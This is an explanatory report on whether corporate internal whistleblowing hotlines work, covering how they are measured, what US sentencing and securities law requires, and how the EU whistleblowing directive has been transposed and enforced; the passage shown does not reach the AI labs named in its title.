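# Do Internal Whistleblowing Hotlines Work? The Evidence from Corporate Compliance and Its Application to AI Labs

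## What an internal hotline does and what it means for one to work

An internal hotline is a phone line, web form or email address through which staff can report misconduct to their own organisation outside the chain of command. Companies, government departments and universities run them. *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a voluntary guideline from the International Organization for Standardization, uses a broad definition of misconduct that includes fraud, bribery, breaches of the organisation's own code of conduct, bullying, gross waste, and anything that puts public health, safety or the environment at risk. A report made to a regulator, a court, the police or the press instead of the employer is an external report. Employers set up hotlines partly in the hope of hearing about a problem before any of those outside parties do.

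Employees can usually take a concern to their supervisor. That route fails when the supervisor is part of the problem, or when the employee fears retaliation or does not want to be personally involved in what follows. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, give these as the main reasons for a separate channel. They also explain why managers may not want one. Anonymous complaints can displace honest conversation, an employee about to lose their job may file a frivolous complaint to gain legal protection, and every report creates a written record that opposing lawyers can demand in court. A company with those worries may install a hotline because the law requires it, then never promote it or look at what comes in. This is a paper hotline, which exists in policy documents but does not receive, investigate or act on reports.

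### Who runs a hotline and where a report goes

*Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program* reports a worldwide survey that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) and The Institute of Internal Auditors (The IIA) conducted among their members in December 2022 and January 2023. Three quarters of the 1,600 respondents worked for an organisation with a hotline. Of those hotlines, 77% had a dedicated phone number, 72% a web form and 60% an email address, and most had more than one of these. In-house staff alone ran 41% of the hotlines, an outside firm alone ran 11%, and 43% combined the two. In a combined arrangement, the outside firm typically takes the call or hosts the web form and passes the report to the company, whose own staff investigate.

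Someone inside the organisation has to oversee the hotline even when a vendor answers the calls. Internal audit had at least part of that job at 42% of the organisations, and the compliance department and the audit committee (the independent directors who oversee a listed company's accounts and auditors) each did at 36%.

ISO divides the handling of a report into four steps: receiving it, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case. Assessment begins with triage, which means sorting the report by type and urgency and deciding who should handle it. In a review of the research for IZA World of Labor, the economists Yannick Gabuthy and Eve-Angéline Lambert say the organisation should acknowledge the report quickly, check whether it merits an investigation, investigate if so, keep the reporter informed, and then discipline the wrongdoer and protect the reporter. They would have the board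 of directors handle accusations against the chief executive.

Companies handle complaints in more varied ways than the flowchart shows, and an employee reading their policies might not notice the difference. One American auditor told ACFE and The IIA about a working group from human resources, security, legal, compliance and internal audit that assigns each investigation, reviews the results and briefs the chief executive and the audit committee every quarter. A Canadian fraud examiner who had reviewed many companies' procedures described a different and apparently common route, in which a compliance officer who answers to the chief executive decides whether a complaint has merit, and the board may never learn about the complaint.

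### Anonymous and confidential reports

People often confuse anonymous and confidential reporting, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to report. The recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it but keeps the name from others, while an anonymous report hides the name from the recipient too. Under ISO's definition of confidentiality, the recipient may still share the name with people who need it to do their work, and must disclose it if legally required.

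Anonymity therefore protects a reporter against a careless or disloyal recipient, which confidentiality cannot do. But an investigator may be unable to ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions unless the system lets the two exchange messages without a name, and a company can hardly watch for retaliation against somebody it cannot identify. Anonymity also gives little protection if only three people could have known the facts. Confidentiality, too, can hinder an investigation. Kölbel (2026), in *Corporate Control Through External Whistleblowing*, found that the German government's central office for external reports had led to the detection and punishment of only a few corporate crimes. He lists the office's intensive protection of reporters' confidentiality among the likely reasons.

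Fear drives much of the demand for anonymity. *Investigation into whistleblowing in the civil service* (2023), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, covers 78 anonymous cases with a recorded reason for withholding the name. In around 65% of them, the reason was fear of reprisal, recrimination or victimisation.

### The chain from misconduct to correction

For a hotline to put one piece of misconduct right, eight things have to go well. Someone must see the misconduct, recognise it as misconduct and report it. The report must arrive. Investigators must look into it competently and uphold it if it is true. The conduct must then stop, and the reporter must come to no harm. The chance of all eight is a product of conditional probabilities, where the bar means "given that":

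P(success) = P(see) × P(recognise | see) × P(report | recognise) × P(arrive | report) × P(investigate well | arrive) × P(uphold | investigate well) × P(stop | uphold) × P(no harm | stop)

Each factor applies only to the cases that got through all the earlier links. The example below uses invented numbers for a company with 100 real violations.

| Link | Probability | Violations left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
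| Someone other than the wrongdoer sees it | 0.80 | 80 |
| That person recognises it as misconduct | 0.75 | 60 |
| He or she reports it to the hotline | 0.50 | 30 |
| The report arrives | 0.90 | 27 |
| Investigators look into it competently | 0.80 | 21.6 |
| They uphold it | 0.80 | 17.3 |
| The conduct stops | 0.80 | 13.8 |
| The reporter comes to no harm | 0.80 | 11.1 |

No link in this company is terrible. Most are decent, and still only about 11 violations in 100 end well.

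A product of probabilities can never be larger than its smallest factor, so one bad link limits the whole result. Suppose the company investigates only one report in ten competently, with everything else unchanged. The final figure falls from 11 to 1.4, and it could not rise above 10 even if every other link were perfect. A publicity campaign that persuaded every witness to report would raise the figure only from 1.4 to 2.8, compared with a rise from 11 to 22 in the original company.

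The links also affect one another over time. In the table, the conduct stops in about 14 cases, and in nearly three of those the reporter suffers for it. Colleagues notice this, and if it halves the share of witnesses who report the next year, the final figure halves too. According to Gabuthy and Lambert's review for IZA World of Labor, witnesses stay silent because they fear the consequences, don't know the procedure or expect that nothing will happen, and people are less likely to report a close colleague or their own supervisor. The fear and the sense of futility are judgments about the later links. Harm in the last link can also take forms other than dismissal. ISO counts a change of duties, a poor performance rating, isolation and disclosure of the reporter's identity.

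This arithmetic leaves out violations that come to light in other ways, such as through an auditor or a conversation with a manager. Some of the violations reported through the hotline would have come out like that anyway. The arithmetic also leaves out mistaken and malicious reports, which affect the substantiation rate, a common statistic that measures the share of investigated and closed reports found to be wholly or partly true. If the company receives 27 mistaken reports alongside the 27 true ones, and investigators rightly reject all the mistaken ones, they uphold about 17 of 54 reports. That is a substantiation rate of 32%, although they have upheld 64% of the true reports. An outsider who sees only the 32% cannot tell whether the investigators are missing real misconduct or correctly clearing innocent people.

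### Four meanings of "work"

ISO defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. This definition is of little help here, because a company that planned only to have a hotline would meet it by opening one. People who say that a hotline works may mean that staff use it, or that it detects, corrects or deters misconduct. Each claim needs different evidence, but evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

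Use is the easiest to measure. Companies count the reports they receive, and an outsider can send a test report to see whether anyone answers. ACFE and The IIA asked executives and directors how their organisations assessed their hotlines. Two thirds said they tracked the number of complaints in a period, 47% tracked the share of complaints investigated or substantiated, 13% tracked reports of retaliation, and 11% measured nothing. The most common measure therefore covers the first half of the chain, and few companies measure the last link.

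Showing that a hotline detects wrongdoing requires evidence that its reports were true and revealed something the organisation did not already know. Substantiation rates provide evidence on the first point, and surveys of how each known fraud first came to light provide evidence on the second. A hotline can receive many reports and still do badly on both.

To judge whether a hotline leads to correction, one needs to know what happened after an investigator upheld a report, and organisations often lack that information. British civil service bodies reported 939 concerns to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the civil service, between 2019-20 and 2021-22. The National Audit Office found that about 12% of completed investigations, 76 cases, established wrongdoing. Of these, 49 led to disciplinary action or a change of policy or procedure. Seven led to no action, and in 19 the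 organisation had no information or recorded the action as "not known". The Cabinet Office held no central figures on complaints of victimisation by people who had reported. These public data are unusually good, but they don't show how much misconduct went unreported or what happened to the people who spoke up.

Deterrence is the hardest claim to test because violations that never happened can't be observed. Researchers have to compare organisations with one another, or the same organisation over time, and look for differences in outcomes such as later fines and lawsuits. Kölbel judges that there is still only preliminary evidence that external reporting makes companies more compliant or deters wrongdoing across a market. A hotline that deters well also leaves less to report, so anyone who counts reports can mistake success in the fourth sense for failure in the first.

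### Why a low number of reports is ambiguous

The number of reports about real misconduct is the number of violations multiplied by the chance that someone reports each one. Two hypothetical firms of 1,000 people could each receive ten such reports a year, one because staff witness 20 violations and report half, the other because staff witness 200 and report one in twenty. Both firms would have the same report volume (the number of internal reports, usually given per 100 employees a year), so that figure alone can't show which has more misconduct.

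The National Audit Office concluded that a very low number of concerns in the civil service may mean few problems or little confidence in the arrangements for raising concerns. Five organisations accounted for about 77% of all concerns, but the auditors warned against inferring that those five faced the greatest risks. A rise in reports is also hard to interpret. When more people made external reports to the National Audit Office itself, its *Whistleblowing annual report 2023-24* (2024) suggested that the rise was partly due to greater awareness after a government campaign and the office's own investigation, but did not rule out an increase in malpractice.

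The solution is to measure one of the two factors separately, most simply by asking staff in an anonymous survey what they have seen and whether they reported it. Survey questions about trust also help. In the civil service's 2022 staff survey, 75% of respondents in the median organisation were confident that their employer would properly investigate a concern under the Civil Service Code, but only 52% thought it safe to challenge the way things are done. Those answers give some indication of how likely a witness is to report, but not of how much wrongdoing there is to witness.

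### Selection bias, correlation and who supplies the numbers

Selection bias is error that arises because the cases studied differ systematically from the cases one wants to know about. It is a constant problem here, since most wrongdoers try to hide what they do. Suppose a company suffers 100 frauds, of which the hotline exposes ten, auditors expose ten, and 80 stay hidden (invented numbers again). A study of the 20 known frauds would find that the hotline exposed half of them, although it exposed only a tenth of all the frauds. Kölbel cites several estimates in which the true volume of corporate crime clearly exceeds the recorded cases.

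A good hotline can be correlated with a good outcome without causing it. In the survey by ACFE and The IIA, 54% of respondents whose hotline was run solely by an outside firm called it very or extremely effective, against 39% of those whose hotline was run only by in-house staff. Perhaps employees trust outsiders more. But organisations with a dedicated fraud department also gave higher ratings than those without one (53% against 35%), and a company that takes fraud seriously may well pay for a fraud department, an outside vendor and competent investigators. If so, hiring an outside vendor would not make a careless company take fraud seriously.

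Controlled experiments address this problem by changing one thing at a time, but their settings are artificial. According to the review in IZA World of Labor, about 20% of empirical studies of internal reporting are experiments, and about 60% ask people what they would do in a hypothetical scenario. Saying you would report a boss is much easier than doing it. Many samples also consist of students or people in a single occupation.

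Much of the remaining evidence comes from people with a stake in hotlines. Kölbel observes that commercial providers supply most of the data on how often people report and what happens to their reports, and that interested organisations run many of the large surveys, whose quality is hard for outsiders to judge. Stubben and Welch obtained their nearly two million reports from NAVEX, a company that sells hotline systems. In the survey by ACFE and The IIA, 44% of respondents rated their hotline very or extremely effective. Half of the hotline users in that survey were internal auditors and another fifth were fraud examiners or investigators, so many were rating a system they helped to run.

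None of this makes the figures false. These people know hotlines well, and few others have the records. Their interest shows more in how they interpret ambiguous figures. Ethico's *DOJ Compliance Program Evaluation Criteria 2025*, a guide from a hotline vendor, calls low reporting rates "a red flag" and offers two explanations, that employees do not know about the channels or do not trust them. It does not mention that there may have been little to report.

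## What United States law requires of a hotline and what it gives in return

Few American laws require a company to run a hotline. The best known requires companies listed on a stock exchange to have one for reports about accounting. For other companies, the law mostly offers an incentive. Prosecutors and judges may treat a company more leniently in a criminal case if it had an effective compliance program, and the official definition of such a program includes a channel for reports.

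### Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. Section 301 requires each listed company's audit committee to set up two procedures. The first is for "the receipt, retention and treatment of complaints" from anyone about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing. The second is for "the confidential, anonymous submission by employees" of concerns about questionable accounting or auditing, as quoted in KnowledgeLeader's *Establishing an Effective Complaint and Confidential, Anonymous Reporting Process*. In practice, an employee must be able to report without giving a name.

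Congress imposed this requirement indirectly. The act directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, to make the exchanges refuse to list any company that does not comply, according to a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett. Delisting would do such serious harm to most companies that it is an unlikely punishment for leaving a hotline unanswered.

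Section 301 does not apply to private companies, however large. A listed company can satisfy it with a channel that does not accept complaints about safety, harassment or pollution. Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) pointed out that neither the act, nor the rules under it, nor the extensive commentary on both addressed what the committee must do with a complaint. Of the eight links from misconduct to correction, section 301 deals with the arrival of the report and barely addresses the investigation. It also contains no test of whether the channel works. Companies do not have to publish the number of reports they receive or check that a caller gets through, though researchers have since run such a check themselves.

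According to the Journal of Accountancy (2010), a separate part of the act, section 806, bars listed companies from retaliating against whistleblowers in securities fraud cases and lets the employee sue.

Some private companies have duties from other sources. Federal procurement rules require many government contractors to have a code of ethics and, on larger contracts, usually an internal reporting mechanism such as a hotline. In 1996 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which is influential in American company law, held in the *Caremark* case that directors have a duty to see that their company sets up adequate information and reporting systems. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) traces both developments partly to rules that Congress commissioned for the narrower purpose of punishing convicted organisations.

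### What counts as an effective compliance program

The US Sentencing Commission, an agency within the federal judiciary, writes guidelines that judges must consult, though not obey, when they sentence an offender. Its chapter on organisations took effect in 1991. The current text, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), says that an organisation with an effective compliance and ethics program uses due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and promotes a culture of ethical conduct and respect for the law. At a minimum it must have or do seven things (§8B2.1):

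1. Standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime.
2. A board that understands and oversees the program, a senior person with overall responsibility, and someone who runs it from day to day with adequate resources and direct access to the board.
3. Reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of illegal conduct out of positions of authority.
4. Training for directors, managers and employees.
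5. Monitoring and auditing, periodic evaluation of the program itself, and a system for reporting.
6. Incentives to follow the program, and discipline for those who commit crimes or fail to take reasonable steps to prevent them.
7. A reasonable response once a crime comes to light, including changes to the program if it needs them.

The organisation must also assess periodically which crimes it is most at risk of.

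The hotline is part of the fifth item. The company must "have and publicize a system" through which employees and agents can report actual or potential crimes, or ask for guidance, "without fear of retaliation". The system "may include" anonymity or confidentiality, so neither is required.

Unlike section 301, this clause applies to every kind of organisation and to all crimes, offers a benefit instead of imposing a duty, and makes anonymity optional. To qualify for the benefit, an organisation must have staff who know about the channel and are not afraid to use it, conditions that section 301 doesn't mention. A company can't meet them just by hiring a vendor. The clause covers only crime, so it excludes practices that are dangerous but legal.

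Two passages make the standard easier to meet. Failing to prevent the crime does not by itself show that the program was ineffective, since otherwise no convicted company could qualify. Small organisations can also be less formal, such as by training people at staff meetings and having managers walk around and watch.

### How a program changes the fine

The guidelines multiply a base fine by a factor that depends on the company's conduct. The base fine is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table that ranks offences by seriousness (currently $8,500 to $150 million), the company's gain from the crime, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

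The judge then works out the culpability score, the number of points that sets the range of the fine. Every organisation starts at 5. The judge adds:

- 1 to 5 points if people in authority took part in the crime, condoned it or were wilfully ignorant of it, with more points for larger organisations
- 1 or 2 points for similar misconduct in the past
- 1 or 2 points for violating a court order or a condition of probation
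- 3 points for obstructing justice

The judge subtracts 3 points for an effective compliance program. The judge also subtracts points for how the company behaved once it knew about the crime: 5 if it promptly reported itself before an investigation was imminent, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility; 2 if it only cooperated and accepted responsibility; and 1 if it only accepted responsibility.

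The score determines a minimum and a maximum multiplier. For a score *s* between 1 and 10 and a base fine *B*, the published table amounts to a simple formula:

fine range = 0.2 × *s* × *B* to 0.4 × *s* × *B*

A score above 10 counts as 10. At a score of 0 or less, the range is 0.05 × *B* to 0.20 × *B*.

Suppose a company of 3,000 people faces a base fine of $10 million. No one in authority was involved, and the company has no record and did not obstruct the investigation.

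| What the company did | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program, no cooperation | 5 | 1.00 to 2.00 | $10m to $20m |
| Effective program, no cooperation | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0.40 to 0.80 | $4m to $8m |
| Effective program and self-report | 5 − 3 − 5 = −3 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $0.5m to $2m |
| Self-report, no program | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $0.5m to $2m |

The program alone takes 60% off the fine. A self-report takes off 90% to 95% with or without the program, as the last two rows show, because it already brings the score down to the floor. In this simple case, the program's only added benefit is that a judge may treat a score below zero as a reason to choose a fine near the bottom of the range.

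But a company can only report a crime it knows about. If a hotline report alerts the board to a fraud six months before an investigator would have found it, the company can report the fraud in time to qualify for the five-point deduction, which is larger than the three points the guidelines offer for having a compliance program.

Once the range is calculated, as in the example, the judge chooses an amount within it, adds any illegal gain the company hasn't otherwise given up, and applies the maximum set by statute. The calculation has changed little recently. The 2025 edition deleted ten policy statements on special circumstances, such as official corruption and threats to the environment, but did not change the score or the multipliers. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) revises the table of base fines, and the Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines*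 (2026) give 1 November 2026 as the effective date.

### When a company loses the credit

A company with a good program still loses the three points if it learned of the offence and unreasonably delayed telling the authorities, although the guidelines allow it a reasonable time to investigate first. The second row of the table therefore covers a rather narrow case, in which the company did not find out in time to report.

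A company also loses the credit if a senior person took part in the crime, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. Senior people include directors, executive officers, substantial owners, the heads of major business units or of any unit with 200 or more people, and those responsible for the compliance program. If the person ranked lower but had real discretion, or the organisation had fewer than 200 employees, the judge presumes that the program was ineffective unless the company proves otherwise.

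Since 2010 the guidelines have included an exception, and this is where a hotline has the largest role. A company keeps the credit despite a senior person's involvement if it meets four conditions. Whoever runs the program must be able to report directly to the board or its audit committee. The program must have detected the offence before outsiders did or were reasonably likely to. The company must have reported the offence promptly, and nobody who runs the program can have been involved in it.

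Suppose the chief financial officer of the company in the example took part in the crime. At a company of that size, this adds 4 points, for a score of 9 and a range of $18 million to $36 million. A self-report lowers the score to 4 and the range to $8 million to $16 million. If the company also meets the four conditions, the score is 1 and the range is $2 million to $4 million. So the program is worth most when an employee has used it to report an executive, provided the report went to someone who could take it to the board without going through that executive. The Canadian fraud examiner described to ACFE and The IIA an arrangement in which a compliance officer who answers to the chief executive decides what the board hears. That arrangement would probably fail the first condition.

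### Eleven organisations in thirty years

Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organisations between fiscal years 1992 and 2021. Grilli and colleagues, who work for the Sentencing Commission, found that 11 of them received the credit for an effective program. The fine calculation applied to only 2,421 of the 4,946 organisations, partly because it excludes environmental crimes and most food, drug, import and export offences. The 11 organisations that received the credit were about 0.5% of that smaller group.

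The commission knew the size of ten of the 11, and six of those had fewer than 50 employees. Seven of the 11 had points added because people in authority had been involved in the crime or tolerated it. Nine had cooperated with investigators, but none had reported itself.

The latest figures show no surge in self-reporting. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* reports that courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal year 2025 and applied the fine calculation to 36 of them. None of the 36 had reported its offence to the authorities. Environmental crimes were the most common type, at 37% of the year's cases, and even a good hotline could not have reduced the fines for those crimes by this route.

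Almost no company may have an effective program, but the number 11 can't establish that, because the data suffer from extreme selection bias. A company whose program prevents crime never comes before a judge. If the program catches a crime early and the company reports it, prosecutors may decline to bring charges or settle out of court, and again no judge works out a score. Suppose prosecutors let off 99 of every 100 offending companies that have good programs. The credit would then be rare because good programs are so valuable, and the commission's table would look much the same as if good programs did not exist.

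The same objection applies to a stronger claim by Grilli and colleagues. They report that 89.6% of sentenced organisations had no compliance program at all, and take this to suggest that the lack of an effective one may contribute to prosecution. But 70.4% of the sentenced organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms seldom have formal programs whether they break the law or not. To learn anything about the effect of programs, we would need to know how many similar firms that were never sentenced had one. Programs have also become more common among sentenced organisations. Fiscal year 2021 was the first in which more than half (58%) reported having one.

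The figures show that a company can't count on the credit once it reaches sentencing. Over the thirty years, 398 sentenced organisations had some kind of program, and 11 got the deduction. Some of the 398 committed crimes that the fine calculation doesn't cover. Others presumably had weak programs or guilty executives, but the published figures don't separate these reasons. Because the deduction is granted only about once every three years in the whole country, saving money at sentencing is a weak reason for a board to want a hotline.

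Courts sometimes impose a compliance program. The guidelines call for probation if an organisation with 50 or more employees has no effective program when it is sentenced, and the judge can make setting one up a condition. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reports that judges ordered 18 of the 110 organisations to do so in fiscal year 2025, which made the otherwise optional hotline a legal duty for those 18.

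### What prosecutors ask about a hotline

A compliance program usually helps a company more before charges than after conviction. In 1999 Eric Holder, then deputy attorney general, issued a memorandum listing the existence and adequacy of such a program among the factors for prosecutors to weigh in deciding whether to charge a company. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, first issued in 2017, sets out the questions prosecutors should ask about a program. Grilli and colleagues summarise the three main ones: whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, and whether it works in practice.

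In its section on confidential reporting, the September 2024 edition of the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* tells prosecutors to ask whether a company has an anonymous channel and, if not, why not. They should find out how the company publicises the channel, whether anyone has used it, and whether the company checks that employees know about it and feel comfortable using it. They should also ask who investigates reports, how the company keeps investigations independent, how quickly it responds, whether it looks for patterns across reports, and whether it periodically tests the hotline, for example by following one report from start to finish. The 2024 edition added questions about practices that discourage reporting, training on whistleblower protection laws, and whether a company that disciplines people for misconduct treats those who reported it differently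 from those who did not.

These questions cover much more than section 301 does, including nearly every step from the decision to report to the safety of the reporter. A hotline that exists only on paper would do badly on most of them. But the questions have no required answers or passing score, and a prosecutor asks them only when the company is already under suspicion. Much of the evidence comes from the company and its lawyers, in private negotiations. Nobody outside the department can count the cases in which a hotline changed a prosecutor's mind, although the 11 credits that judges gave can be counted.

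### Rewards and protection for people who report internally

In August 2024 the department's Criminal Division started a pilot program that pays people for original information about certain corporate crimes if the information leads to a forfeiture of more than $1 million. The reward can be up to 30% of the first $100 million forfeited. In May 2025 the division added customs fraud, procurement fraud, sanctions offences and other crimes to the list.

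Large rewards for external reports could lead employees to bypass internal hotlines, so the program includes rules to prevent this. An employee who reports internally and then goes to the department within 120 days is treated as having reported to the department on the day of the internal report. Using the company's own reporting system can also increase the reward. A company that reports itself within 120 days of receiving the employee's complaint can still qualify for a decision not to prosecute, even if the employee reached the department first. It must also meet the other conditions, which include cooperating and repairing the harm. A company that leaves a hotline complaint unread for four months can therefore lose its best chance of avoiding charges.

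The law on retaliation has the opposite effect. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformed financial regulation, gave whistleblowers a stronger remedy than Sarbanes-Oxley had. Under Dodd-Frank, a dismissed employee can sue directly in federal court, has years to do so, and can recover double the lost pay. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee must first complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and recovers the lost pay once, with interest.

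The Supreme Court held unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation does not protect employees who report only within their company. The property company Digital Realty Trust had dismissed Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers. He had not gone to the SEC, and he sued under Dodd-Frank after missing the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint. The court ruled against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. The SEC had interpreted the law to cover internal reporters too, but the court found the text too clear to allow this.

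An employee of a listed company who reports only to the hotline is still protected by Sarbanes-Oxley if the report concerns one of the kinds of fraud the act covers. But the difference in protection now gives a lawyer good reason to advise an employee who has found securities fraud to tell the SEC before telling the company, or at the same time. Companies wanted the narrow reading of Dodd-Frank because it would spare them some lawsuits, but it also gives their employees a reason to bypass the hotline.

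### Do the incentives reward appearance?

Some legal scholars think the whole approach is a mistake. William Laufer's *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (1999) argues that buying compliance can lead to less of it. The paper compares a compliance program to insurance. A company buys as much as it needs to protect itself from liability, and then has less reason to be careful, just as a fully insured driver might. The program can also help the company blame a crime on a disobedient employee, which shifts the risk to people with less power.

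Kimberly Krawiec (2003) argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that internal compliance structures may largely be window dressing, which makes a company look legitimate and lowers its liability. She reasons that a judge can easily check that a company has a code of conduct, a training course and a phone number, but can hardly tell whether they deter misconduct. If the law gives credit for what is easy to see, companies will supply that. She adds that the legal standard for an "effective" program is vague, so lawyers, consultants and compliance staff, who earn their living from these programs, fill in the details. Official figures cited by Grilli and colleagues put the number of compliance officers in the United States at 291,000 in 2021, up from 198,000 in 2011, although the category is broad.

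A hotline illustrates Krawiec's concern. A company can inexpensively hire a vendor and put up posters within weeks, and this is the part that people can see. A serious investigation of a profitable executive is expensive and hard for outsiders to observe.

The Sentencing Commission, which wrote the guidelines, disagrees. Its staff members Grilli and colleagues conclude that the guidelines appear to have achieved their goal of reducing crime, and that programs built on their criteria improve behaviour. The thirty years of sentencing data in their review can't support the claim, for the reasons given above.

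The better reply to both critics is that the rules require more than the appearance of a program. If appearances were enough, judges would probably have given credit far more than 11 times, since 398 sentenced organisations had some sort of program. The 2010 exception applies only if the program detected the crime in time. The department's criteria, which came long after both critics wrote, include whether anyone uses the hotline and whether the company has followed a report through to the end, and records of completed investigations are much harder to fake than a policy document.

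This answers Krawiec better on sentencing than on charging decisions, where most of the benefit lies and where nobody publishes the reasoning. It does little to answer Laufer, because a company could have a hotline that works well for reports of petty theft by junior staff and still use the program to shield its executives. If Krawiec is right, many companies that satisfy section 301 on paper will have hotlines that fail the person who calls, and outsiders can check this without access to a prosecutor's files.

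## What the European Union's whistleblowing directive requires and what it has changed

The European Union requires internal hotlines far more widely than the United States does. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers most employers with 50 or more workers, whether or not they are publicly traded, and sets deadlines for responding to the person who reports. A directive binds governments, and each must pass a national law to carry it out, a step called transposition. An employer in Lyon therefore has somewhat different duties from one in Copenhagen.

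The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an official EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, published its *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* in 2026. The evaluation traces the law partly to scandals such as LuxLeaks, in which insiders exposed confidential tax deals in Luxembourg. It also cites a 2017 EU opinion survey in which 81% of people who had experienced or witnessed corruption had not reported it, mainly because they feared retaliation.

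### Which employers and which breaches

Private companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. Some firms, including many in finance, need one whatever their size. Public bodies need one too, although governments may exempt those with fewer than 50 workers and municipalities with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants.

Companies with 50 to 249 workers may share the staff and systems that receive and investigate reports. Five small manufacturers could jointly pay for one investigator. Each company would still have to keep whistleblowers' identities confidential, give them feedback and address any breach. The directive does not offer this option to larger companies, though a company of any size may hire an outside firm to run its channel.

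The directive protects contractors, trainees, volunteers, shareholders, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. It covers only reports about breaches of EU law in the areas it lists, which include public procurement, financial services, product safety, the environment, public health, consumer protection and data protection. An act that defeats the purpose of a rule counts as a breach even if it is technically legal. Theft from the till or bullying by a manager would usually fall outside the directive.

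Governments may go further than the directive requires, and several have. According to the EESC, French law protects people who report a threat to the public interest even if nobody has broken a law, and Danish law covers serious offences of any kind and serious workplace harassment.

### What happens after a report

Suppose an engineer reports a falsified emissions test on 1 March. Under the directive, the employer must acknowledge the report within seven days, by 8 March. An impartial person or department must follow it up diligently and stay in touch with the engineer. The employer must give the engineer feedback within three months of acknowledging the report, by 8 June at the latest. If the employer never acknowledges it, the three months run from the end of the seven days, so the deadline is still 8 June.

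These deadlines require the company to respond, but not to finish investigating. The directive defines feedback as information about what the employer has done or plans to do, and why. A company that spent one afternoon on the complaint could meet the deadline by writing in June that it had found nothing and closed the case. The engineer would at least know the status of the complaint, which section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not require companies to share.

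The directive requires governments to penalise anyone who hinders reporting, retaliates, brings vexatious lawsuits against a reporter or reveals the reporter's identity. Its list of offences does not expressly include failing to set up a channel or leaving reports unread. The EESC notes that Denmark does fine employers that fail to set up a channel or to handle reports properly. In a country without such fines, an employer whose hotline exists only on paper faces less risk.

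### Outside reports, retaliation and anonymity

The engineer can skip the internal channel, go straight to the competent public authority and receive the same protection. Governments must encourage people to report internally first if the employer can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation, but they can't require it. A European employee also loses no protection by trying the company first, whereas an American with evidence of securities fraud does under the *Digital Realty* ruling.

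Going to the press is riskier, because the directive protects people who do so mainly when an external report has led to no appropriate action in time, when the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or when an external report would probably fail or lead to retaliation.

If the company dismisses the engineer in July, he or she has to prove in court that he or she made the report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the dismissal was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds". This matters because the employer holds most of the evidence about its own motives. But Nowers and Terracol (2026), in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*, think the phrase is too loose. An employer might satisfy it by producing another reason, such as poor performance, even if the report prompted the dismissal.

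The directive lets each member state decide whether employers must accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified gets full protection against retaliation. But where national law has no rule on anonymous reports, employers can apparently ignore them. NAVEX's *Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) found that about six in ten reports were anonymous at the median organisation based in Europe.

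### Late laws, fines and a review

Governments had until 17 December 2021 to pass their laws, and could give companies with 50 to 249 workers until 17 December 2023 to set up channels. According to the EESC, only Malta, Portugal and Sweden had notified complete laws by the 2021 deadline. In January 2022 the European Commission sent formal warnings to the other 24 countries. Most finished in 2023, and Estonia and Poland were the last, in 2024.

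The Commission took six governments to the Court of Justice, which ruled against Poland in April 2024 and the other five in March 2025. The Court's *Failure to fulfil obligations* (2025) lists the later fines: €34 million for Germany, €2.3 million for the Czech Republic, €1.75 million for Hungary, €500,000 for Estonia and €375,000 for Luxembourg. Estonia also faced €1,500 for each further day without a complete law. The penalties were for lateness and were unrelated to how well any employer's channel worked.

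Some of the laws passed on time were also flawed. In its first assessment of the national laws, published in July 2024, the Commission found that every country had adopted the main provisions, but that many had made mistakes on what the law covers, who qualifies for protection and how to penalise retaliation. Some left out volunteers, trainees or contractors. Nowers and Terracol point out that others restricted direct reports to the authorities or made protection depend on the reporter's motive, neither of which the directive allows. According to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937*, the Commission has taken no enforcement action over these substantive faults.

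Several groups reviewed the directive again in 2026, and Nowers (2026) summarises three of their studies in *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*. The Government Accountability Project and the Whistleblowing International Network, two organisations that support whistleblowers, scored the national laws against 20 standards. The average score was 14.2, and every country scored between 10 and 18. Most laws scored well on who is protected and badly on compensation. Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption, found that penalties ranged from €15 to €1 million and judged that authorities rarely impose them.

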